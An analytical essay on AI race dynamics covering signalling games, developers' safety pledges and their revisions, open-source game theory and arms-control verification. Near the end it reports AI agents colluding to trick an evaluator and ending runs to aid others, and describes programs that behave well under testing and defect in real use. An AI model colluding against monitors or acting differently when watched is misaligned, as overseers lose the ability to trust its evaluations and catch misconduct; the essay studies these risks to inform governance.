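A text can affect how likely a reader thinks a rival is to show restraint and how much the reader thinks could be gained by racing. In the first game at the start of the report, a developer that shows restraint gets 4 if its rival does too and 0 if the rival races, while a developer that races gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 1 if the rival also races. A developer that thinks its rival has a 0.6 chance of showing restraint should therefore show restraint itself.

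Suppose a warning convinces this developer that its rival is probably racing, so its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back falls to 0.4. That change alone would lead it to race. But the warning also convinces it that a race endangers everyone, which lowers its payoff by 1 whenever either side races. Restraint is now worth 4 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, and racing is worth 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the developer still holds back. If its estimate had fallen to 0.3, racing would have been slightly better, at 0.6 against 0.5.

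Urging readers to win could instead raise the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 5. That creates the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a developer does better by racing no matter how much it trusts its rival. So warnings seem less likely to cause a race than calls to win one, but they can still make a race more likely if readers believe the claims about the rival and ignore those about the danger.

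"Situational Awareness", a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, urges America to win the AI race. He argues that a healthy lead over China would give America time to make its systems safe and let it negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and America would spend its lead on safety. They warn that in a race the rival may win, a war may start, or people may lose control of AI altogether. They also fear that even if China isn't racing now, it could feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

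"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is harder to classify. It uses the phrase "global Russian roulette" for a race in which several powers accept a serious risk of losing control of AI. But its proposed remedy relies partly on states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Reading these texts could make someone more afraid of a race or of losing it.

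"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the leading American company slows down and the results are largely good, while in the other it keeps racing and AI takes over. A critical essay from Perry World House, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes a passage in which the characters believe they must continue or "catastrophically lose to China". Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the passage as a warning about how people might reason, but a reader who already fears China may find the reasoning convincing.

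### Did officials act on these texts?

Vice President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read "AI 2027," Kokotajlo's paper. Lawfare quotes him as worrying in the same interview that an American pause could leave people "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The warning had reached a very senior official without persuading him that a pause was safe. The interview doesn't show that the paper made him more eager to race, since he had already argued against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris that February, two months before it appeared.

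In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The timing looks more suspicious than in the previous case, and the essay may have influenced the commission, but the dates can't establish that because people were already making the comparison. Transformer repeats a report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was only a sales pitch, so race talk doesn't always persuade the people who hear it.

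The export controls on advanced chips that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022 are a more plausible example of a publication influencing policy. In 2021, a report by a national commission chaired by Schmidt had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, then went to the White House and helped to prepare the controls. The report may still have mattered less than the appointment of people who already agreed with it. The controls came more than a year before "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" and "AI 2027", so none of those texts can have caused them.

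Companies have often used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use national security language to prevent regulation. If so, the language may help them get a policy they wanted for other reasons.

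American chip policy supports this interpretation. The Biden administration cited competition with China when it restricted chip exports. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and the government loosened some restrictions. Since officials can use the idea of a race to justify opposite policies, it probably doesn't determine which one a government chooses. It may still make restraint harder to defend, because any proposal to slow down sounds like accepting defeat.

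Talk of a race may have the same effect in China. America's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by saying that the country was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference that year complained that this made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, but the evidence is one person's remark, reported second-hand, and it concerns an official plan, which a foreign government has much more reason to take seriously than an essay.

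### How to test the claim

Race talk and real rivalry tend to increase together, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed the literature and found that AI is described as a "cold war" largely because officials and commentators see it as vital to national security. If so, rivalry produces at least some of the talk. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, built software that finds phrases such as "robotic arms race" in news and social media. The software could help show whether competitive language comes before or after changes in spending, but not what would have happened without that language.

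None of these works tests whether race language causes racing. Researchers could test this by running a simulated crisis in which everyone gets the same facts about a rival, but one group is told the situation is a race and another that it is a shared safety problem. They could then compare how much safety each group gives up. A third group could read a warning about the dangers of racing, to check whether warnings backfire. Former officials would make better participants than the general public, since a change in public opinion might never affect what a government does.

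Until somebody runs such a test, there is little reason to think that papers like these started the rivalry, which is older than most of them. The stronger concern is that they exaggerate a rival's intentions. Writers can reduce that risk and still discuss the danger by saying how strong the evidence is that the rival is racing at all.

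## Can a developer or state make its stated goals believable?

People would find it harder to exaggerate a rival's intentions if the rival could state them convincingly. A developer or government that wants to avoid a race can say so, but one that intends to win no matter what has reason to say the same, because rivals who believe it may slow down. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and there is no penalty if it is false. Cheap talk can help actors who already know they want the same outcome, such as two cautious developers choosing a date for a pause, but it does little to convince a doubtful rival that a developer is cautious.

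Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, shows why. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a developer is cautious at t. It then sees the developer do something that a proportion a of cautious developers would do, and a proportion b of other developers. The rival's new estimate is

ta / [ta + (1 − t)b].

If t is 0.4 and 95% of each kind of developer would promise to put safety first, trust after the promise is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.57), which is still 0.4. Any statement that both kinds make equally often leaves trust unchanged.

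Now suppose 90% of cautious developers would admit outside evaluators, but only 30% of the others would, because they have more to hide. If the developer admits them, trust rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. This is above the one-half threshold in the first assurance game, so a rival that would have raced now prefers to hold back. If the developer refuses, trust falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.42), or about 0.09.

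How much trust rises depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which here is three to one. A rival that began with trust of only 0.1 would end at 0.25 and would still race. If a law made every developer let evaluators in, rivals would learn nothing about a developer's intentions from its doing so, although they could still learn something from the evaluators' findings.

The example also assumes that a cautious developer will show restraint, but it needs reassurance about its rival too.

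### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why peaceful states can frighten each other. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A state that buys tanks because it fears an invasion can also use them to invade, so its neighbours buy tanks too.

Jervis thought the problem was mildest when defending was easier than attacking and when defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones. A peaceful state could then show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons. AI developers have no equally clear way to do this. A company can use the same data centre to train a model that repairs software flaws or one that exploits them. A developer that hurries now to gain time for safety work later also looks much like one that only wants to win.

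Scholars known as offensive realists conclude that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues instead that trustworthy actors can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

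### When does a signal separate the types?

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model and tested it in a laboratory. The model has two types of player, benign and hostile, with these payoffs:

| Player and choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Benign, defects | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile, cooperates | 1 | −1 |
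| Hostile, defects | 2 | 0 |

A benign player has the preferences of an assurance game, while a hostile player has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile player gains by exploiting the other side. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be benign.

The players meet twice, and the first round's payoffs are α times as large as the second's. A hostile player might cooperate in the first round to look benign, then exploit the other player in the second. Cooperating in the first round lowers its payoff by α, whatever the other player does. If the trick works, it gains 2 in the second round when the other player is benign, which has probability t, and nothing otherwise. Faking is therefore not worthwhile if α is at least 2t.

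A benign player also takes a risk by cooperating first. It gains α if the other player cooperates and loses α if the other defects. On average, it loses α(1 − 2t) when trust is below one half. In return, it can expect 2t from mutual cooperation in the second round, so it should cooperate if α is at most 2t / (1 − 2t). When α is between these two limits, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, which reveals each player's type.

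| Initial trust (t) | Lowest stakes at which hostile players won't fake | Highest stakes benign players will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd concluded that suitable stakes for a first gesture exist however little the players trust each other, and that distrustful players need only start smaller. But the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a trust level of 0.1, a gesture must be worth at least a fifth of the later stakes to be credible, but one worth more than a quarter is too dangerous. Real rivals don't know these numbers and could easily choose a gesture outside that range.

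Yoder and Haynes found in the laboratory that benign players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and many pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation considerably harder, although Kydd's theory implies that smaller first steps should overcome it. Costly signals seem to help, but a rival may believe them less than it rationally should.

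Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a halt to nuclear testing, but the Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests. His later concessions were larger. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Western leaders became much more trusting over these years, as the theory predicts. But the Soviet economy was in serious trouble, so a hostile leader might also have cut the army to save money.

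The model suits AI developers in one respect, because they deal with each other often and can start with small steps. It suits them less well if one breakthrough could decide the race, since a developer that lost ground through an early gesture might never get a second round.

### Charters, rules for models and governance

Developers publish several kinds of documents about their aims, and some are easier to test than others. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, promises that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Keeping this promise would be a major sacrifice, but OpenAI gave up little by making it because OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

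The charter also promises to spread the benefits of AGI widely. Bostrom explains that a credible promise of this kind would help because developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But the company can weaken or drop this promise by rewriting the charter.

Published rules for how a model should behave are easier to check. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such rules, and anyone who uses their models can look for violations. But the public can't test models that a company uses only internally, or find out whether it trained a model towards aims it left out of the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including training that conflicts with the company's published constitution for its models.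 These records could be strong evidence if an independent person could see them.

A governance structure can be a costly signal because it gives power to people whom the managers don't control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, helps choose the company's board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But the board can change the safety policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

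Formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. An outsider who had relied on the board's legal powers would have overestimated how much it could restrain the company.

### Making claims checkable

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and nearly 60 co-authors from companies, universities and non-profits published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer followed them. They wanted developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to confirm or refute, and recommended ten ways of producing that evidence.

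Four of these were institutional: independent audits, teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for outsiders who report problems, and shared records of AI incidents. Three involved software, including audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system. The other three involved hardware, including precise measurement of how much computing power a project uses.

A promise OpenAI made in 2023 shows why that last kind of measurement would be useful. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The promise included a number, which made it better than a vague statement of concern, but outsiders had no way to measure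 the share the team actually received.

Developers have mostly adopted the proposals that give outsiders little power over them. Attack exercises and rewards for finding flaws are now common at the largest companies, while independent auditing has developed slowly. In July 2026, six years after the paper, Anthropic still described outside review of its risk reports as an experiment because there were no established organisations or procedures for it. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits.

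In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, gives some reasons for the delay. A reviewer with access to secret information could criticise the company publicly, and the company would find it hard to reply without revealing secrets. Many potential reviewers also have friends at Anthropic or might receive donations from its staff. The risk of public criticism would also make a review a good signal, since a company with bad practices would have more to fear from it.

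### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and listed the safeguards the company would need at each one. In the original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

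Many people took this as an unconditional pledge, but it had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

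Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals, and to publicly grade its progress on those goals.

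In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be unclear. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

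The policy also includes a collective action argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the pledge was making Anthropic's judgements of risk less reliable. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop development, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He didn't think anyone had yet made an unreasonable decision. This is a serious objection to strict pledges in general, because a developer that has promised to act on evidence of danger has a reason to avoid finding it.

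He accepts that a pause could sometimes be a credible warning. But he thinks that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look deluded and encourage its competitors, some of which would see the pause as an opportunity. If he is right about those competitors, they have prisoner's dilemma preferences, so reassuring them would not make them slow down. He also thinks a company in the lead can propose a halt more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

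### The critics' reading

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as replacing hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already altered some requirements when they became inconvenient. This has some support. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't call for that protection.

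In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic staff said the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Another argued that people had relied on the pledge, even in choosing careers. Critics also objected that a company has not made a commitment if it can change the terms whenever it likes.

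Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on the pledge. He also said that Anthropic couldn't revise the policy at will, since he had begun pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. Such a delay does make revising the policy harder, but outsiders can't see most of it, and the company could make its next revision easier. Karnofsky did accept that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

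Karnofsky says the pledge did influence Anthropic's behaviour while it lasted. He credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and doubts they would have done this as well otherwise. A promise that a company can revise may therefore still improve safety, even if it is not firm enough to reassure a rival. This is an employee's account of his own project, although the safeguards are public enough for outsiders to test.

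### What a revision does to later promises

Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer is reliable about keeping promises when doing so becomes difficult, and the developer then drops one. If 30% of reliable developers and 80% of unreliable ones would have dropped it, the observer's confidence falls to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.24), or about 47%. If the promise was so badly designed that both kinds were equally likely to drop it, confidence stays at 70%. Much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics is about how likely each kind of developer would have been to drop the promise.

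The timing of the revision matters because an unreliable developer would probably enjoy the good reputation that a pledge brought, then drop the pledge just before it became hard to keep. Karnofsky similarly says that a last-minute change would send a worse signal than a principled revision. But this revision was not especially early. Two weeks before it, Anthropic (2026) had said that its latest model didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement. Karnofsky worked on the change for a year, which suggests that this model didn't prompt it, though he also says the old requirements were becoming more burdensome as capabilities grew.

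Dropping a pledge can also make similar pledges by other companies less informative, because if developers learn that they can abandon one with little penalty, reckless developers have less reason not to make one. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. On balance, they still prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a pledge it wouldn't keep. That seems right on accuracy, but rivals and governments have also lost a pledge they could have held Anthropic to.

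Anthropic can try to rebuild trust by keeping its new promises. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. A developer that cared little about safety could also have launched them, so the launch reveals little about Anthropic's motives, like a first round with very low stakes in Kydd's model. Williams and Freund suggest firmer but still fairly cheap promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals.

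Laws can also penalize developers for breaking their promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers may still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons, so the law makes it riskier to ignore a promise secretly but doesn't stop a company from withdrawing one openly.

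### OpenAI's conditional rule

OpenAI changed a similar commitment in April 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

OpenAI's exception resembles the one in Anthropic's second version more than it resembles version 3.0. OpenAI still starts from its stricter requirements and would have to announce any departure from them, whereas Anthropic now starts from lower requirements and adds stricter ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Outsiders can watch for OpenAI's announcement, which makes its arrangement a somewhat better signal. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone would be alarmed if a company used such an exception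 today. OpenAI also judges for itself whether its conditions are met, which may tempt it to exaggerate how careless its rivals are.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about delay, which apply once it has a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to match their precautions and delay if necessary. Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which is true of any developer.

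The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, but it depends heavily on openness. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors control their risks, or even what their unreleased models can do. A careful competitor that kept its precautions secret might therefore never trigger the promise. Two companies that adopted the same rule could both end up safe, but they could also keep racing while each waited for evidence that the other had become careful.

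## Would actors cooperate if they could read each other's decision rules?

Companies waiting for evidence of each other's caution could stop waiting if each could read the exact procedure the other will use to decide. Game theorists study this extreme case in open-source game theory. The central result is that players who can read each other's procedures can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance alone gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

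### A program that recognises its own copy

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player writes a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. One such program is "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect".

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two developers get 4 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while one that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both submit the same program, which holds back if the rival's program has identical text and races otherwise. Both then hold back and get 4. If one developer submits anything else, its rival races and it gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, a developer can switch to racing without affecting its rival's choice, but here the switch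 also makes the rival race.

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since a developer gains nothing by holding back against a program that always races. There are also many unequal equilibria, because Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. For example, both developers could submit a program that has A always hold back and B race 70% of the time, but has each race if the other submits a different text. A then gets 1.2 on average and B gets 4.7. A still does better by accepting, because refusing gives it at most 1.

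This looks a lot like extortion. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time, but if B could publish first and make its choice irrevocable, it would have a reason to publish the 70% version. It would also have a reason to do so before A published a version that favoured A. If both rushed to commit to the versions that favoured them, the texts would not match, so A and B would race and get 1 each.

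### Why exact copying is fragile

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that the copy-matching program defects if there is a single irrelevant difference between the two programs' code, such as an added comment.

The 2016 paper therefore calls the equilibrium highly fragile. Two developers with the same intentions would race even if their programs differed only in variable names.

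A developer could list the programs it is willing to cooperate with, but it would have to judge every one of them in advance. Its program could instead simulate the other program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A program can avoid this endless loop by cooperating without simulating, with some small probability each time, and simulating otherwise.

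### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use programs that reason about each other's code instead of checking whether it matches their own. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

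It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

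1. If A has a proof, B is true, because the second program cooperates when it can prove that the first will. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each part, so by step 1 both would be true.
3. The system can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

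*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a similar derivation for a FairBot that plays against a copy of itself. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and design PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits programs that always cooperate. A developer that promised restraint whatever its rivals did would therefore do badly against a rival that followed PrudentBot's rule.

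### When readable rules go wrong

FairBot can search for a proof of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that stop searching at a fixed length. They compare two rules:

- the strict rule, which they call DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate;
- the lenient rule, which they call CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

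If the search limit is high enough, two strict programs cooperate and two lenient programs defect, even though the lenient rule looks more likely to lead to cooperation. The derivation above explains both results, because it also works with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two strict programs would do, and around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect.

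If the search limit is too low for either program to find a proof, each falls back on its default and the results reverse, so two lenient programs cooperate and two strict ones defect. More visibility can therefore end cooperation that existed only because neither side understood the other. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider adopting something like the strict rule before they reveal their inner workings.

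Earlier researchers could not prove what happens when the two rules meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The lenient program is the strict one with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, so every proof one could find has a mirror image for the other, and their searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the strict program would have proved that the lenient one cooperates, but the lenient one would defect, which is impossible. So both searches fail, the strict program defects, and the lenient one cooperates and is exploited.

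Even experts can misread a short rule. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and say that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone if the limit on its proof search is high enough. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the program proved the statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof whatever its opponent does.

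### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also study cases between complete secrecy and complete visibility. Instead of the opponent's text, a program receives a belief, which gives a probability for each program the opponent might be. It works out which of these programs it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, there must be at least an 80% probability that the opponent is a program it would cooperate with.

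Transparency is measured from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Programs are easy to confuse if they behave alike in one version, and if they have similar code in the other.

The researchers tested eight short programs, not language models. Two make the same choice against every opponent, four simulate how the opponent treats certain simple programs, and the other two follow the strict and lenient rules. If both programs cooperate, each scores 2, and if both defect, each scores 0. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other loses 1. The researchers calculated the equilibria, then simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common.

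With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in complete cooperation, and the strict program survived in every one. With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly at a threshold. When similar behaviour caused the confusion and caution was 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it.

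 That level of transparency leaves about as much doubt as a choice among three equally likely programs.

| Caution | Threshold when similar behaviour causes confusion | Threshold when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, although a few cycled without settling. The sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The numbers come from one small set of programs, so they are not evidence of how much a real company would need to reveal.

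A theorem in the same paper seems more useful. The theorem is that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, transparency makes no new outcome stable, and in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program from outside. If the program can detect when it is being tested, it can behave well in every test and still defect in real use.

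### Companies and states

A company's safety policy is a decision rule of a sort, but nobody could prove from it what the company will do. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, for instance, depends on what its managers count as strong evidence. Staff may also follow habits or private instructions that aren't in any document. Publishing the policy would then add little, by the theorem above, because the company could change its conduct without changing the text.

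Programs in these models also can't change after reading each other. A company can read its rival's promise of restraint and then revise its own, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper, explains that cooperation often needs institutions that change the payoffs or make conditional commitments binding. The models assume such an institution already exists, but two rival states would have to build one.

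Critch and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" stating that each will cooperate once it knows the other will, and that the inspection records let both know this. The affidavit doesn't enforce anything, so it works only if both institutions follow this rule and the inspections are good enough to show it. Critch and colleagues also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty. If two programs each cooperate with probability 0.9 once they can prove the other is at least that likely to cooperate, they cooperate with each other at least 80% of the time.

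People may be able to bring about an outcome by expecting it. Critch and colleagues cite economists who argue that currency crises can start this way, but they also cite Paul Krugman's objection that such crises are very hard to tell from those that were coming anyway. None of this work tests whether companies or governments reason like the programs.

Comparing strict and lenient rules may still help developers write conditional promises, because which promise is safer depends on how much they can check. A strict promise, to hold back once they have verified a rival's restraint, requires good inspection. A lenient promise, to hold back until there is proof that the rival is racing, works better when developers can see little, but it leaves them open to a rival that hides its conduct.

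### People outside the game

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma cover only the players, so cooperation that benefits both players can harm everyone else. This is why Duclaux and colleagues call their result collusion. They are interested in systems where AI agents check each other's work and report misconduct. If each agent gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports, staying silent is the cooperative choice, and it defeats the purpose of the checks. Their concern comes partly from reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator in 2026, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

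They conclude that designers should control how much such agents can learn about each other. They expect greater transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, but they haven't tested this.

If two AI developers knew each other's decision rules, they could use that knowledge to keep up safety testing, which would benefit the public. They could also use it to keep prices high, which competition law forbids, or to keep quiet about a danger they have both found. The mathematics is the same in each case, so a regulator would need to know what the developers are cooperating on as well as whether they are cooperating.

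## Can rival states check each other's AI work without exposing secrets?

A state that promises to hold back once a rival has done so needs inspections to confirm the rival's restraint. But a state that lets a rival inspect its AI work may reveal methods the rival can copy or weaknesses it can attack. Arms control has the same problem, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the transparency-security trade-off.

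Arms control is rare, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state that isn't cheating could prove it by letting the other side inspect. Neither side would need to trust the other if both had enough access to notice any violation quickly. So they ask why states refuse access.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much?

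In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build new weapons and another tries to find out whether it is doing so. The monitoring state can respond with an attack, sanctions or more weapons of its own. An agreement is possible only if it meets two requirements:

- transparency: the chance of catching a violation is high enough to make cheating unattractive;
- security: the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

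In a simplified example, a state gains 6 if it cheats on an AI agreement undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is d, the expected gain from cheating is 6(1 − d) − 4d, or 6 − 10d, so d must be at least 0.6 to deter it. If the rival's spies and satellites provide only a 0.3 chance of catching it, the two states also need inspections.

Now suppose that using inspections to raise the chance of detection to d also gives the rival military information worth 5(d − 0.3), and that the rival would lose 2 by breaking the agreement. The rival will keep the agreement as long as d is no more than 0.7, so both states can accept inspections that put d between 0.6 and 0.7. If the information were worth twice as much, the rival would keep the agreement only if d were no more than 0.5, and no level of inspection would work. Better satellites could still save the agreement if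 they raised the chance of detection to 0.6 without inspections.

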